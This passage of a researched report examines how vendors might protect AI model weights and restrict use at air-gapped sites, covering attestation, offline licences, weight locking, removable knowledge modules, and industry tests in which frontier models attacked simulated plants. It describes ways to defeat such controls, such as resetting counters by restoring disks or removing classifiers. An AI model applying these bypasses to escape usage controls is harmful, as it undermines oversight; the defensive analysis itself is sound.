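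Software reaches air-gapped GDC in a similar way. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, staff download it on a connected machine, copy it to a portable drive and compare its checksum, a hash of the whole file, with the expected value. This check detects a damaged file, but it detects a deliberate substitution only if the expected value came through a channel that the attacker could not also change. The "zero-touch updates" that SiliconANGLE lists among GDC's features cannot literally be zero-touch on an air-gapped system, because staff have to carry the files in.

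### Who could hold the key

Air-gapped GDC includes its own key management service. It uses hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that store and use keys without revealing them. Google describes the service as a way for customers to encrypt their stored data with keys they manage. It is unclear whether these devices also hold the key to Gemini's weights.

Google could arrange this in several ways, and the choice affects how well the weights are protected from the customer.

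| Possible arrangement | Could the customer's administrators get readable weights? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The customer controls the key store | Yes, by approving their own software and releasing the key to it | Only the contract restrains the customer |
| Google supplies a sealed key store that accepts only rules Google has signed | Only by breaking the hardware or finding a flaw in its software | The customer depends on a device it cannot inspect or reconfigure |
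| Google encrypts the key for one particular server | Only by breaking that server or finding a flaw in its software | If the server fails, its replacement needs a new key from Google |

If the customer controls the key, encryption still protects against a burglar who takes the disks or an office worker who copies a backup, but not against the customer's own administrators. To restrict them, the vendor has to keep control of the key or of the rules for releasing it, even though the device that applies those rules is in the customer's building.

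A customer may reasonably object to putting such a device on its most sensitive network. Gekker and colleagues note that key management has significant policy implications, and that in today's TEE systems the hardware vendor controls the keys by default. A government that runs Gemini this way has to trust Google's software and the attestation keys that NVIDIA and Intel build into their chips. An outsider who obtained one of those keys could make a false attestation report look genuine.

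### What encryption does not limit

Encryption makes it much harder to steal a usable copy of the weights. In the earlier example, an employee could still carry out the 500-gigabyte model on a pocket-sized drive, but the files would be useless without the key.

Attestation can help the customer too. In its dispute with Anthropic, the US government argued that a vendor might secretly alter a future model. If the measured record includes a hash of the weights, the customer can confirm that the running model is the one it tested. Attestation would not reveal a fault already present during the tests.

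None of this restricts what an authorised user can request. An engineer with a valid login can use Gemini for anything it will do, and the TEE will protect that conversation like any other. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) recommends TEEs to defend against model theft, and measures including output filters and use restrictions to defend against large-scale misuse, including cyberattacks.

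Gomes also lists TEEs as a defence against distillation. Gekker and colleagues are more cautious, and their reasoning is stronger. Even a perfectly sealed module has to give the user answers, which reveal something about the model. At an air-gapped site, an authorised user might collect these answers for months without the vendor knowing, but would still have to get them out of the building.

SiliconANGLE reports that Google's release includes tools to detect harmful content and enforce policies. These tools might limit misuse, but it is unclear whether an air-gapped customer can switch them off. If the tools run outside the measured software, an administrator could remove them and the key store would still release the key.

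### A restricted package for a power company

The vendor can enforce limits on use by including them in the software that attestation checks. Suppose a power company wants an AI security tool to test equipment in an isolated laboratory. The vendor delivers one package containing the encrypted weights and these programs and settings:

- a classifier that scores every request and answer;
- a list of four approved engineers, each identified by a hardware sign-in key;
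- a counter that refuses further requests after 500 in a day;
- a list of the laboratory addresses that the tool may contact;
- a program that writes a signed log.

The model accepts requests only through this package. For example, an approved engineer signs in and asks the tool to test a flaw in a protective relay, a device that trips a breaker when it detects a fault. The package checks the engineer's key, adds one to the counter, scores the request, and lets the tool connect to the relay because its address is on the list. A fifth engineer gets no answer, even with administrator rights on the server.

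Suppose the administrator deletes the classifier so that a colleague can get past a refusal. This changes the package's hash, so the next time the server starts, the final record doesn't match the approved value. The checker does not release the key, and the weights stay encrypted. If the administrator instead tries to alter the classifier while it is running, the TEE should block access to the classifier's memory.

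Each restriction in the package has a weakness. If the request counter is an ordinary file, the administrator can shut down the server, restore the previous day's copy of the disk and get another 500 requests. To prevent this, the package needs a hardware counter that can only go up. The address list keeps the tool off a neighbouring utility's network, but the engineer can copy an exploit from the screen and run it on another computer. The classifier makes the same mistakes as it would in a hosted service, and any correction has to arrive on a drive.

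The list of engineers raises a question of authority. If the list is part of the measured software, the power company needs a new release from the vendor whenever somebody resigns or joins the team. Alternatively, the package could accept a separate list signed by the company's head of security. This would be much quicker, but the company would then decide who uses the tool, and a dishonest head of security could approve anyone. (The vendor could put an expiry date in the same package.)

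Attestation shows which software is running but doesn't prove that it is safe. If the program that receives requests has a flaw, the checker will still approve it. This matters more for an AI security tool than for most software, because an approved engineer could ask the model to search its own package for such flaws. A sensible vendor would run the same search before delivery.

The company's own security team would also have trouble investigating a suspected takeover of the package by an intruder, because the hardware is built to prevent anyone from looking inside the TEE. Gekker and colleagues list this among the problems that keep organisations from using confidential computing for AI. The signed log would help if the package records enough detail and somebody outside the group of four engineers reads it.

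### The cost in speed

NVIDIA quotes Sachin Gupta of Google Cloud as promising customers security "without compromising on performance or operational ease". The company gives no test conditions, so a buyer can't tell which GPUs, model or prompt length the promise applies to.

Some slowdown is likely because the server has to encrypt data passing between the main processor and the GPUs. Calculations inside a GPU should run at close to normal speed, so the slowdown should be greatest when the server loads the weights or handles many short requests, and smallest when the model works for a long time on one task. Gekker and colleagues say the field still needs thorough measurements across different hardware, models and workloads. A power company could measure the slowdown itself by running the same job with protection on and off.

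A modest slowdown would matter little for much security work. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took about 15 hours. If protection made a job of that length 10% slower, it would take about an hour and a half longer, and an overnight inspection could usually accommodate that.

### Physical access

In October 2025, university researchers reported that they had broken current Intel and AMD TEEs on machines they had physical access to, and both companies replied that they had not designed the products to resist such attacks. Ansari notes that makers of confidential computing systems generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. According to a RAND report that Ansari quotes, the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

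That exclusion is reasonable in a cloud company's data centre, where guards keep strangers away from the servers and the company would lose its customers if its own staff attacked the servers. It is a much bigger problem at a customer's site, because the customer owns the server, employs the guards and can open the case at any time. An air gap makes tampering even harder to detect, because the machine cannot alert the vendor.

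The danger depends on who the customer is. Ansari divides attackers into commercial companies, well-resourced non-state groups, and states. Companies mostly attack software and settings, and existing protections such as signed firmware can deal with much of this. Well-resourced groups can buy equipment for selective physical attacks, and states have specialised chip laboratories. An ordinary water company with one server and no hardware laboratory is unlikely to extract Gemini's weights, but a foreign intelligence agency that bought the same server through a front company might.

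Ansari argues that protection doesn't have to be perfect, because even a state could not afford to take apart thousands of chips one by one. This is persuasive for rules that govern large numbers of chips, such as a treaty limiting how much computing a country uses to train models, but much less so for protecting weights. Every server at every customer's site may hold the same model, so an attacker needs to succeed only once and can then copy the files at almost no cost.

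For similar reasons, tamper evidence would help less here than in the nuclear inspections that Ansari takes as a model. Inspectors who find a broken seal can investigate or impose a penalty, but by then the stolen weights would already be in use elsewhere. Seals, cameras and surprise visits are still worth having, because a customer that expects to be caught has more to lose by tampering. However, secure sites would have to agree to the visits, and some would refuse to admit a vendor's inspector.

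### The secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues propose dedicated hardware to protect weights from the most capable attackers. A secure weight module would store the weights and run the model inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. It would accept requests and return answers, but have no command for reading the weights.

Today's trusted execution environments (TEEs) run on general-purpose processors and depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. The proposed module would have no operating system or drivers and could not run other programs. Its chip would perform only the operations needed to run a model. One area of memory would hold the weights, which the owner could write only once, and a separate area would hold requests, intermediate results and answers. Fixed connections between the two would prevent weights from reaching the output. A separate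 monitor would watch for invalid operations, and the enclosure would erase its secrets if it detected tampering. Because the device would be so simple, engineers might also be able to prove some of its security properties mathematically, which is impractical for an ordinary GPU with billions of transistors.

Banks and certificate authorities already use hardware security modules, which work on the same principle. But those devices protect small keys and perform simple calculations, whereas a secure weight module would have to contain something close to a full GPU, with its heat and power consumption. Gekker and colleagues aim for it to run large models with less than a 10% loss of performance, and they expect the design of the special chip to limit speed more than the security measures do.

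Several parts of the design need new research. Existing tamper-resistance standards were not designed specifically to resist attacks by states, and leading firms estimate that developing that level of resistance would take between 18 months and four years. The module would also need to limit how much its answers reveal about the model. It might hide the model's intermediate reasoning, add small random changes to its output, or monitor questions for patterns that suggest distillation. Cryptographers spent decades working out which operations a hardware security module can safely offer, but no comparable body of work exists for running AI models.

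Gekker and colleagues think a complete module is probably several years from production. It would suit an air-gapped site better than a TEE does, because its designers assume that an attacker may have physical possession of the device. But the basic design does not control who may use the model or for what. A power company's engineer could still ask a perfectly sealed model for an exploit, so the vendor would also need to build a classifier or a user list into the module. If the memory accepts weights only once, replacing an outdated model might require a new module.

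### Which hardware controls exist

Ansari rates 20 hardware-related controls as deployable now, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Most concern international treaties or the training of large models, but several would also be useful to a vendor whose model is on someone else's server.

| Control | Use at a customer's site | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Checking that nobody has opened or moved the server | Deployable now |
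| Remote attestation using existing commercial TEEs | Confirming approved software before releasing a key | Near-term |
| Attestation that resists a state with physical access | Protecting weights from a hostile owner | Requires research |
| Detailed proof of what a GPU is being used for | Showing that the customer kept to agreed uses | Requires research |
| Metering on the chip | Enforcing a usage cap in hardware | Requires research |
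| Hardware off-switches | Stopping a server after permission ends | Requires research |
| Approval by several parties using cryptographic keys | Preventing either side from changing the rules alone | Speculative |

Ansari rates attestation with commercial TEEs as near-term, although Google's connected version of Gemini already depends on it. This is mainly because the existing products meet a commercial need, while Ansari is considering whether regulators could rely on the same technology when the machine's owner is trying to deceive them. An air-gapped AI security tool is closer to the regulators' case, because the vendor can't watch the owner and the weights are valuable enough to attract a serious attacker.

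Model size can also be a limitation. Ansari, citing earlier work, writes that current GPU protection does not cover jobs spread over several GPUs and that NVIDIA plans to add this. The 500-gigabyte model in the earlier example would need at least four H200s, so the connections between those GPUs would need protection too. Google's connected server has eight H200s and hosts Gemini inside TEEs. Either this limitation has eased since the work Ansari cites, or each copy of the model fits on a single GPU. Google does not explain which in its documentation.

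New hardware features also take years to reach customers. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years before enough of the chips are in use. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so hardware that reaches customers in the 2030s will come too late to keep any of today's models exclusive. Google Cloud already lets GDC customers run open models on the same servers instead, and anyone can download those models' weights without a key.

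## Expiring licences and weights that need a key

Encrypting a model's weights can stop a power company's staff from copying them, but the company can keep using the model after its permission ends. The vendor cannot send a shutdown command across an air gap, so the mechanism that ends use has to be on the site from the start.

Researchers have worked on two controls. The first is an offline licence, which expires on the machine itself. In the second, the vendor holds back part of the model, so that a copy without that part is useless, or at least worse at dangerous tasks. Companies already sell many of the components for offline licences, but the complete system is still only a proposal. The second control exists as research code, and most of the tests used small models.

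### Licences for AI chips

Offline licensing for AI began as a way to control chips. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed having AI chips record snapshots of the models they trained, so inspectors could check the owner's account of the training. In 2024, Onni Aarne, Gabriel Kulp and their colleagues proposed chips that would work only with an up-to-date digital licence. A smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out, and a government could revoke access by not renewing the licence.

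*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a chip maker could install as a firmware update. The licence is a small file signed by a regulator. It identifies one chip, includes a licence number and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week.

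When the chip starts, it checks that:

- the device number in the licence matches its own;
- the licence number is higher than any it has used before;
- the allowance makes sense (it isn't negative, for example);
- the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.

If the licence is valid, the chip records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and checks for another licence. The owner of an air-gapped chip would collect the device numbers and send them to the regulator by e-mail or through a website.

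Firmware is only as secure as the chip that runs it. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a common physical attack in which the attacker disturbs the chip's voltage while it checks the firmware's signature. An unprotected chip may then accept false firmware. They propose adding a separate processor that outsiders can audit, inside an enclosure that either shows signs of tampering or responds to it by permanently disabling the AI chip. Their design goals include accurate timekeeping and a rule that any change to the device's instructions requires approval from enough of the parties named in advance.

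Petrie and Aarne wanted such devices ready for large-scale use by 2027. But they estimated that if manufacturers built the device into new AI chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the older ones in frontier development. Counting from their April 2025 paper, that would be roughly 2029 to 2033.

### A licence for the power company's tool

Licensing a whole chip would be a clumsy way to control an AI security tool, because the customer may use the same server for other work. In *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, Vinjam and Narukulla (2025) propose using a trusted execution environment (TEE) to tie a licence for the weights to one device. They believe the idea is new, although Google's encrypted Gemini comes close. Their preprint is a design proposal, and the first author has applied for patents on parts of it.

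The power company's restricted package, described earlier, already contains encrypted weights, a classifier and a list of approved engineers. To add an offline licence, the vendor would sign a file containing the server's identity, the package version, an expiry date and a serial number. Renewal by courier would then go like this:

1. The server writes a request to a drive, including its identity, the serial number of its current licence and a new random number.
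2. An employee takes the drive through the site's outgoing check and sends the request from a connected computer.
3. The vendor confirms that the company is still entitled to the tool, then signs a new licence containing the same random number.
4. Someone scans the new file and carries it in.
5. The package checks the signature, identity, serial number and random number, and replaces the old expiry date with the new one.

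If the site has a data diode pointing inwards, the vendor can send a new licence every week without waiting for a request. This saves the trips, but the vendor never learns whether a licence arrived.

The courier can also bring the vendor some of the information that the air gap blocks. Petrie and Aarne suggest making each new licence depend on evidence that the owner has followed the rules. The power company might have to send a signed count of requests and blocked requests, which would reveal much less than a full log of the flaws in its network. If the count were unusual, the vendor could ask questions before renewing the licence.

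A simple date check is not enough to enforce an expiry date, because someone can alter the software to bypass it. Criminals did this with Cobalt Strike, whose authorisation file had an expiry date. In the power company's package, the date check must be part of the software that attestation measures, and the key to the weights must stay locked without a valid licence. The package must also keep checking while it runs and erase the readable weights from memory at expiry. If it checked only at start-up, an administrator could keep using the tool by never switching off the server.

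### Clocks, counters and old licences

The easiest attack on a dated licence is to set the server's clock back. The package therefore needs a clock that the administrator can't change, preferably a battery-powered one inside a tamper-resistant component. An ordinary quartz clock is accurate enough, since it drifts by only minutes a year. As a second check, the package can record the latest time it has read from the clock and refuse to run if the clock shows an earlier one.

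Petrie counts clock cycles instead of using calendar dates, and a security tool could similarly count requests. Counting doesn't require a trustworthy clock, but it limits how much work the tool can do rather than how long it can be used. A customer who lost permission with 500 requests left could use them in one day or spread them over a year.

Usage limits also make it possible to stockpile licences. Petrie proposes that the regulator demand attested proof that the chip has used its old licences before issuing more. Expiry dates largely solve the problem if the vendor doesn't issue future licences in advance, because a licence saved for next year will have expired by then.

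Restoring an earlier copy of the disk could make an old licence look unused, just as it could reset the package's request counter. A one-way hardware counter prevents this replay attack too. AI chips can make such a counter from tiny fuses that they burn permanently, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuses left for this. If each licence burned one fuse, a chip with 100 spare would run out in less than two years of weekly renewals. The package can also block replays by rejecting any reply that doesn't match the random number in the latest request sent by courier.

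Someone who stole the vendor's signing key could make valid licences for anyone. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from more than one organisation, perhaps two out of three. This could also protect a power company if the vendor went bankrupt or refused without good reason to renew the company's licence. If an industry body and a regulator held the other two keys, they could renew the licence without the vendor.

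| Component | Status |
|---|---|
| Signed licence that software can check offline | On sale, as with Cobalt Strike |
| Attestation of a machine and its software | On sale |
| AI chip that rejects unsigned or outdated firmware | On sale, according to NVIDIA's documentation for the H100 |
| Permanent counter for licence numbers on an AI chip | The memory exists, but the spare room is unknown |
| Firmware that stops an AI chip when its licence ends | Petrie's design, with an estimated three months to build a proof of concept |
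| Separate monitoring processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure | Petrie and Aarne's proposal |
| Complete offline licence for an air-gapped AI security tool | On paper |

Researchers who favour such controls acknowledge gaps in the technology. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include offline licensing in a plan for pausing AI development worldwide, but say that some of their mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that need new hardware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, write that many of the technologies they review still have to be built or stress-tested. Both groups are considering governments that would try hard to cheat, so a vendor supplying a security tool to an ordinary utility might accept weaker protection.

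### How long should a licence last?

A short licence ends access soon after the vendor revokes permission, but it gives an honest customer more chances to be locked out by a late delivery. To see the size of this trade-off, suppose that each renewal attempt fails 5% of the time, that failures are independent, and that the vendor is equally likely to revoke permission on any day. A new licence replaces the old one and runs for its full length from the day it arrives.

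If a 7-day licence allows one renewal attempt at expiry, a customer who loses permission has between zero and seven days of use left, or 3.5 on average. The licence needs about 52 renewals a year, and if 5% of them fail, the customer is locked out about 2.6 times a year. Under the same assumptions, a 30-day licence leaves 15 days on average and causes about 0.6 lockouts a year.

If the company starts early and tries to renew the 30-day licence on days 21, 24 and 27, a lockout requires three failures in a row, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. The first attempt usually works, so the company makes about 17 renewals a year and can expect about 0.002 lockouts a year, or one in more than 400 years. However, the tool can keep running for longer after revocation. Because a new licence usually arrives on day 21, the time left is normally between 9 and 30 days, with an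 average of about 19.5.

| Licence | Renewal attempts | Renewals a year | Average use after revocation | Longest use after revocation | Lockouts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Day 7 | 52 | 3.5 days | 7 days | 2.6 |
| 30 days | Day 30 | 12 | 15 days | 30 days | 0.6 |
| 30 days | Days 21, 24 and 27 | 17 | 19.5 days | 30 days | 0.002 |
| 7 days | Days 4, 5 and 6 | 90 | 5 days | 7 days | 0.01 |

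The last row shows that trying to renew early helps more than lengthening the licence. A 7-day licence with three renewal attempts leaves a revoked customer only 5 days of use and locks out an honest customer about once in 90 years. But it requires 90 renewals a year, which is easy over an inward diode but burdensome if a courier has to drive to a remote plant.

A small change to the renewal rules can also lengthen use after revocation. If the vendor added each new 30 days to the end of the old licence, so that the customer lost nothing by renewing early, the average would rise from 19.5 days to 24, and the longest from 30 to 39.

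The calculation's weakest assumption is that failures are independent. A snowstorm or strike can block every attempt for a week, and a site under attack might refuse all incoming drives. If one in ten failures on day 21 has a cause that also blocks days 24 and 27, the 30-day plan produces about 0.09 lockouts a year, roughly forty times as many as if failures were independent. Some of these lockouts would happen during attacks, when the company most needs its security tool.

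None of these schedules stops someone who intends to do harm immediately. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy network took 15.4 hours, so even 3.5 days would allow about five runs of that length, and 19.5 days about thirty. Expiry is much more useful against a customer who would otherwise keep a model for years, as Russian agencies did with Cellebrite's devices.

### What should happen at expiry?

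*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes AI chips that can either shut down or continue at reduced capacity when a licence expires. A defensive tool could instead keep working and raise an alarm.

Stopping the tool when its licence expires gives the vendor the clearest protection. But an offline machine cannot determine why a new licence has not arrived, so any rule that restricts a dishonest customer the vendor has cut off will equally restrict an honest one whose courier is late.

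Slowing the tool down makes little sense for security work. At a tenth of the speed, a 15-hour attack would take more than six days but still succeed, while a defender trying to find an intruder's way in before morning would get no help.

An alarm works well for an honest customer whose licence renewal arrives late. On an isolated site, though, only the customer's own staff would see it, and a customer who had decided to keep using the tool could ignore it. An alarm should therefore be only the first stage of the response to an expired licence.

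It would be better to remove the most dangerous functions first. At expiry, the tool could stop writing exploits and connecting to live equipment, but still review code, explain alerts and suggest repairs. A month later, it could stop working altogether. If the licence expired during an emergency, the power company would still have the remaining functions for that month. A customer whose licence had been revoked would lose the most dangerous functions on time but also keep the rest for another month, so whoever negotiates the contract should count that month as part of the licence.

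The vendor might also leave a sealed emergency licence in the company's safe, valid once for 72 hours. The package would record its use and include that record in the next renewal request. A dishonest customer would gain three days of use, which seems acceptable if it avoids disabling a utility's defences during an attack.

At a site with an inward diode, unlike an air-gapped one, the tool can respond differently to a cancellation and to a lack of messages. It can stop at once when a signed cancellation arrives from the vendor, but lose functions gradually if it receives nothing. A customer could block the cancellation, so the tool must eventually stop if it keeps receiving nothing.

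Whoever signs licence renewals has considerable power over the customer. The June export order against Anthropic shows how quickly a government can direct a vendor to withdraw a model, and withholding a renewal would have the same effect on an isolated site. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve enforcement actions when a monitoring system can also shut things down. For licences, this rule must cover refusals to renew, because a refusal shuts the model down.

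### ADALOC: part of the model as its key

Another approach locks the weights themselves by leaving the model file incomplete. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent example, ADALOC ("adaptable lock"), which uses a small part of a model's own weights as the key. The key is not cryptographic, and the rest of the model remains readable.

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, and each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. ADALOC gives every neuron a score equal to the sum of its weights, ignoring minus signs, so a neuron with weights of 0.9, −1.2 and 0.4 scores 2.5. In each layer, the owner selects the 5% of neurons with the highest scores, stores their positions and weights as the key, and sets those weights to zero in the copy for distribution. An authorised user unlocks the model by restoring the weights from the key.

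With earlier locks of this kind, fine-tuning the model (training it further for a new task) could change the weights so that the locked version worked again without the key. Wang and colleagues avoid this by freezing 95% of the weights and letting the owner change only the 5% in the key. This would be useful behind an air gap, because updating a 500-gigabyte model would require carrying in only about 25 gigabytes.

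To test the lock, Wang and colleagues adapted ResNet-152, an image-recognition network with about 60 million weights, from handwritten digits to harder sets of pictures. They measured accuracy with and without the key, then let an attacker retrain the locked model using up to 20% of the original kind of data.

| Task | With the key | Without the key | After the attacker's retraining | Guessing at random |
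|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (10 kinds of clothing) | 92.6% | 10.0% | 28.3% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 91.3% | 10.0% | 26.6% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 88.9% | 1.0% | 6.1% | 1% |

In the same test, models protected by three older methods still had between 76% and 87% accuracy on CIFAR-100 without the key. ADALOC also worked on BERT, a language model with roughly 110 million weights. Without the key, BERT's accuracy at sorting news articles into four topics fell from 87.2% to 25.3%, about the same as guessing.

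The choice of neurons matters. When the researchers fine-tuned a random 5% of neurons in ResNet-152, the model reached only 28.6% on CIFAR-100. With the highest-scoring 5% it reached 88.9%, slightly better than after fine-tuning every weight. But on one set of social media posts, the language model DeBERTa scored 66.2% with key-only training and 74.5% with full training, so Wang and colleagues overstate their results when they call the two kinds of fine-tuning indistinguishable on every model they tested.

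The mathematical argument is also weaker than the experiments. It shows that if the owner removes a share α of the weights in each of L layers, the variation in the model's output falls to at most (1 − α)<sup>L</sup> of an upper limit on the original variation. With α at 5% and 12 layers, that is 54%, which doesn't by itself make a model useless. The real effect is larger because the owner removes the largest weights, but its size is known only from the experiments.

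### Would this lock hold on a language model?

These results may not carry over to an AI security tool. Wang and colleagues tested models that sort pictures or text into categories, and they acknowledge that abilities may be spread more widely across the weights of models that write text. The 500-billion-weight model in the earlier example is also more than 4,000 times the size of BERT.

The researchers also tested only one kind of attack, retraining. They relied on an earlier paper's analysis for three others: distilling the locked model, pruning it and adding small new modules to it. They left out attackers who use knowledge of how ADALOC chooses its key. Such an attacker would have a good start, because the zeros show exactly which weights are missing and the other 95% are intact. A well-funded thief could also gather far more training text than the 20% used in the test.

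At a site the vendor can't reach, the main difficulty comes after unlocking, because a customer who has the key in ordinary memory has the whole model and can keep it. Wang and colleagues suggest storing the key in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and leave key revocation to future work. If only the critical neurons ran inside the TEE, the customer might record their inputs and outputs and use the records to work out the missing weights. If the whole model ran inside, the vendor could encrypt all of it. A thief would then learn nothing from the encrypted weights, and the protection wouldn't depend on how well a damaged network performs.

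ADALOC's remaining advantages are smaller updates and less data to protect. However, it disables everything at once, so it can't block exploit writing while letting a power company keep using the model for code review. *SECNEURON* (2025) proposes a more selective lock. The developer encrypts neurons according to the tasks they serve, and each customer can decrypt only the ones its permissions cover. This requires finding neurons that serve the dangerous task and little else.

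### Putting dangerous knowledge where it can be removed

Other researchers try to create that separation during training. The developer sets aside part of the network for a dangerous subject and trains the model so that text on that subject mainly changes that part. Deleting that part should then remove the knowledge and leave the rest of the model working. A vendor could deliver the smaller version to most sites, and no one there could unlock the dangerous capability because the weights for it would be missing.

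In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia, letting biology articles update only designated weights. They then set those weights to zero to remove that knowledge. An attacker needed 92 million words and word fragments of biology text to restore it, compared with 13 million for RMU, a method that tries to suppress knowledge in a finished model. The training needed about 6% more computing to reach the same general ability.

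In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) present GRAM, a method that adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of a model. They trained models with 800 million weights on general text and four special subjects: cybersecurity, virology, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The developer can switch each module on or off separately, so one training run yields 16 combinations. Training a separate model for each of the five combinations they compared would have taken five times as much compute.

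With a module switched off, the model had about as little knowledge of that module's subject as one never trained on text about it. The method also tolerates incomplete labelling. When the researchers labelled only half the training data, GRAM predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model would after 60% of its training. A model trained on imperfectly filtered data did as well as an ordinary model after 85% of its training. Even at 60%, a model predicts such text fairly well, because ordinary English and general technical knowledge help a lot in predicting a cybersecurity paper.

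Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of up to 5 billion weights, and the separation improved with size. They don't know whether this trend would continue at the scale of the most capable models, or whether later training to follow instructions would blur the separation.

Both methods require training a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead describes REX, a method for modifying finished mixture-of-experts models. In each layer of these models, a router chooses a few of many small sub-networks, called experts, to process each piece of text. REX finds the experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text, copies eight of them in each layer, and trains the copies on the hazardous text. General text is used to train only the original experts. The developer then deletes the copies and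 uses a mild form of RMU to suppress any hazardous knowledge that remains.

On Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion weights, the score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge fell from 57.6% to 28.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Its general knowledge score fell only from 82.4% to 80.7%. Results for two other models were similar, although one of them, Gemma 4, dropped from 71.4% to 53.6% on school mathematics problems before further training restored most of the loss. Authorised users also lose some cybersecurity performance. With the extra experts in place, Qwen3.5 scored 46.5% on the cybersecurity test, and 50.3% after further training, compared with 57.6% originally.

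Jin and colleagues stress that the removal lasts. After the same further training, Qwen3.5 scored 27.3% on cybersecurity with REX and 40.6% with RMU alone. However, the test gave REX an advantage, because the researchers trained the REX model with its extra experts attached, where they could absorb hazardous material, and removed them afterwards. A developer could update its own model this way, but a customer would receive the model without those experts. The figures therefore don't show how well the removal would survive retraining by a customer.

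| Method | Largest model | What the owner removes | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADALOC | Image and text classifiers with up to a few hundred million weights | The 5% of neurons with the largest weights | Accuracy falls to the level of guessing |
| Shilov and colleagues' method | 254 million weights | Neurons and attention heads reserved for biology | Relearning takes seven times as much text as with RMU |
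| GRAM | 5 billion weights | One module per subject | Close to a model that never saw the subject |
| REX | 35 billion weights | Eight added experts per layer | Cybersecurity score falls from 57.6% to 28.2% |

Removable parts would fit well with an expiring licence. The vendor could leave the general model on the power company's server permanently and encrypt only the attack module under a 30-day licence. When the licence expired, the company would lose the attack module but could still use the general model to review code. The company would have to run the module inside a TEE, since otherwise it could copy the decrypted module on the first day.

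Hacking ability is much less certain to fit in a module. A virology module can hold facts about viruses that ordinary text rarely mentions, but exploiting a flaw in a pump controller mostly takes programming, knowledge of networks and patient reasoning, all of which the code reviewer needs too. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from useful ones when they overlap heavily.

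The existing tests don't show whether a model can still break into a network without its cybersecurity part. GRAM's cybersecurity data came from research papers, and the researchers measured how well the model predicted similar text. Jin and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, but a model could fail those and still find a flaw by reading the code. A more convincing test would remove the cybersecurity part from a strong model, give the rest a simulated network such as Zero Energy to attack, and count how often it still gets in.

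## Network isolation and sector rules in power, nuclear and banking

If a vendor can't remove a model's ability to hack, the company using it can still limit what the model can reach. A power company controls its own network, passwords and procedures, and can tighten them without the vendor's help. These measures also work against models the company never bought, including an attacker's. Regulators in some industries already require several of them, although most of the rules are older than AI security tools.

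### Booz Allen's industrial test

Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that does much of its work for the US government, tested frontier models against industrial equipment at its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes an isolated network that stood in for a manufacturing plant. It had hundreds of devices, including real controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm, as well as a SCADA system, the software operators use to monitor and control a plant.

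According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), Booz Allen published the study on 6 October. The company had split the network into office, intermediate and production zones and used equipment from several manufacturers. It tested two advanced models from leading providers, which it declined to name. The models received the networks' address ranges and general directions, but no source code, engineering documents or advanced guidance on industrial systems.

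The models met all eight of Booz Allen's objectives. Their work ranged from mapping the network to taking control of the robotic arm and moving it. According to Help Net Security, one model that had breached the perimeter took just over 16 minutes to start acting inside the control zone. In a separate test, the models found and moved the arm within a few minutes.

A person had to approve every exploit and every action with a physical effect, so the test doesn't show that a model can attack a factory by itself. But the approvals were a rule of the test, and a real attacker would leave them out. It is unclear whether the 16 minutes include time waiting for approval. If they do, an unsupervised attack could be faster.

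Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article, notes that Booz Allen chose both the environment and the objectives, and that other researchers would need to repeat the test to establish how widely the results apply. Booz Allen calls the results preliminary. Meeting an objective shows that a model can do it, but not how often it would succeed. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* describes its new product Guile, which plants false signals in a network to lead an attacker's AI away from real systems.

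A larger study by the security company Frenos tested whether AI models could plan attacks, not whether they could carry them out. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that Frenos ran 10 models through 16,980 tests involving water and power systems. The three best commercial models produced workable attack plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, compared with 36.2% for the best foreign open-weight model and 5.2% for the best American open-weight model. Frenos supplied the information about the targets, and the models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they didn't have.

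AISI found that open-weight models are only 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks in general. Frenos's percentages can't be converted into months, but they suggest the lag may be longer for industrial systems. If so, restricting the best closed models would give utilities more time than it gives ordinary office networks.

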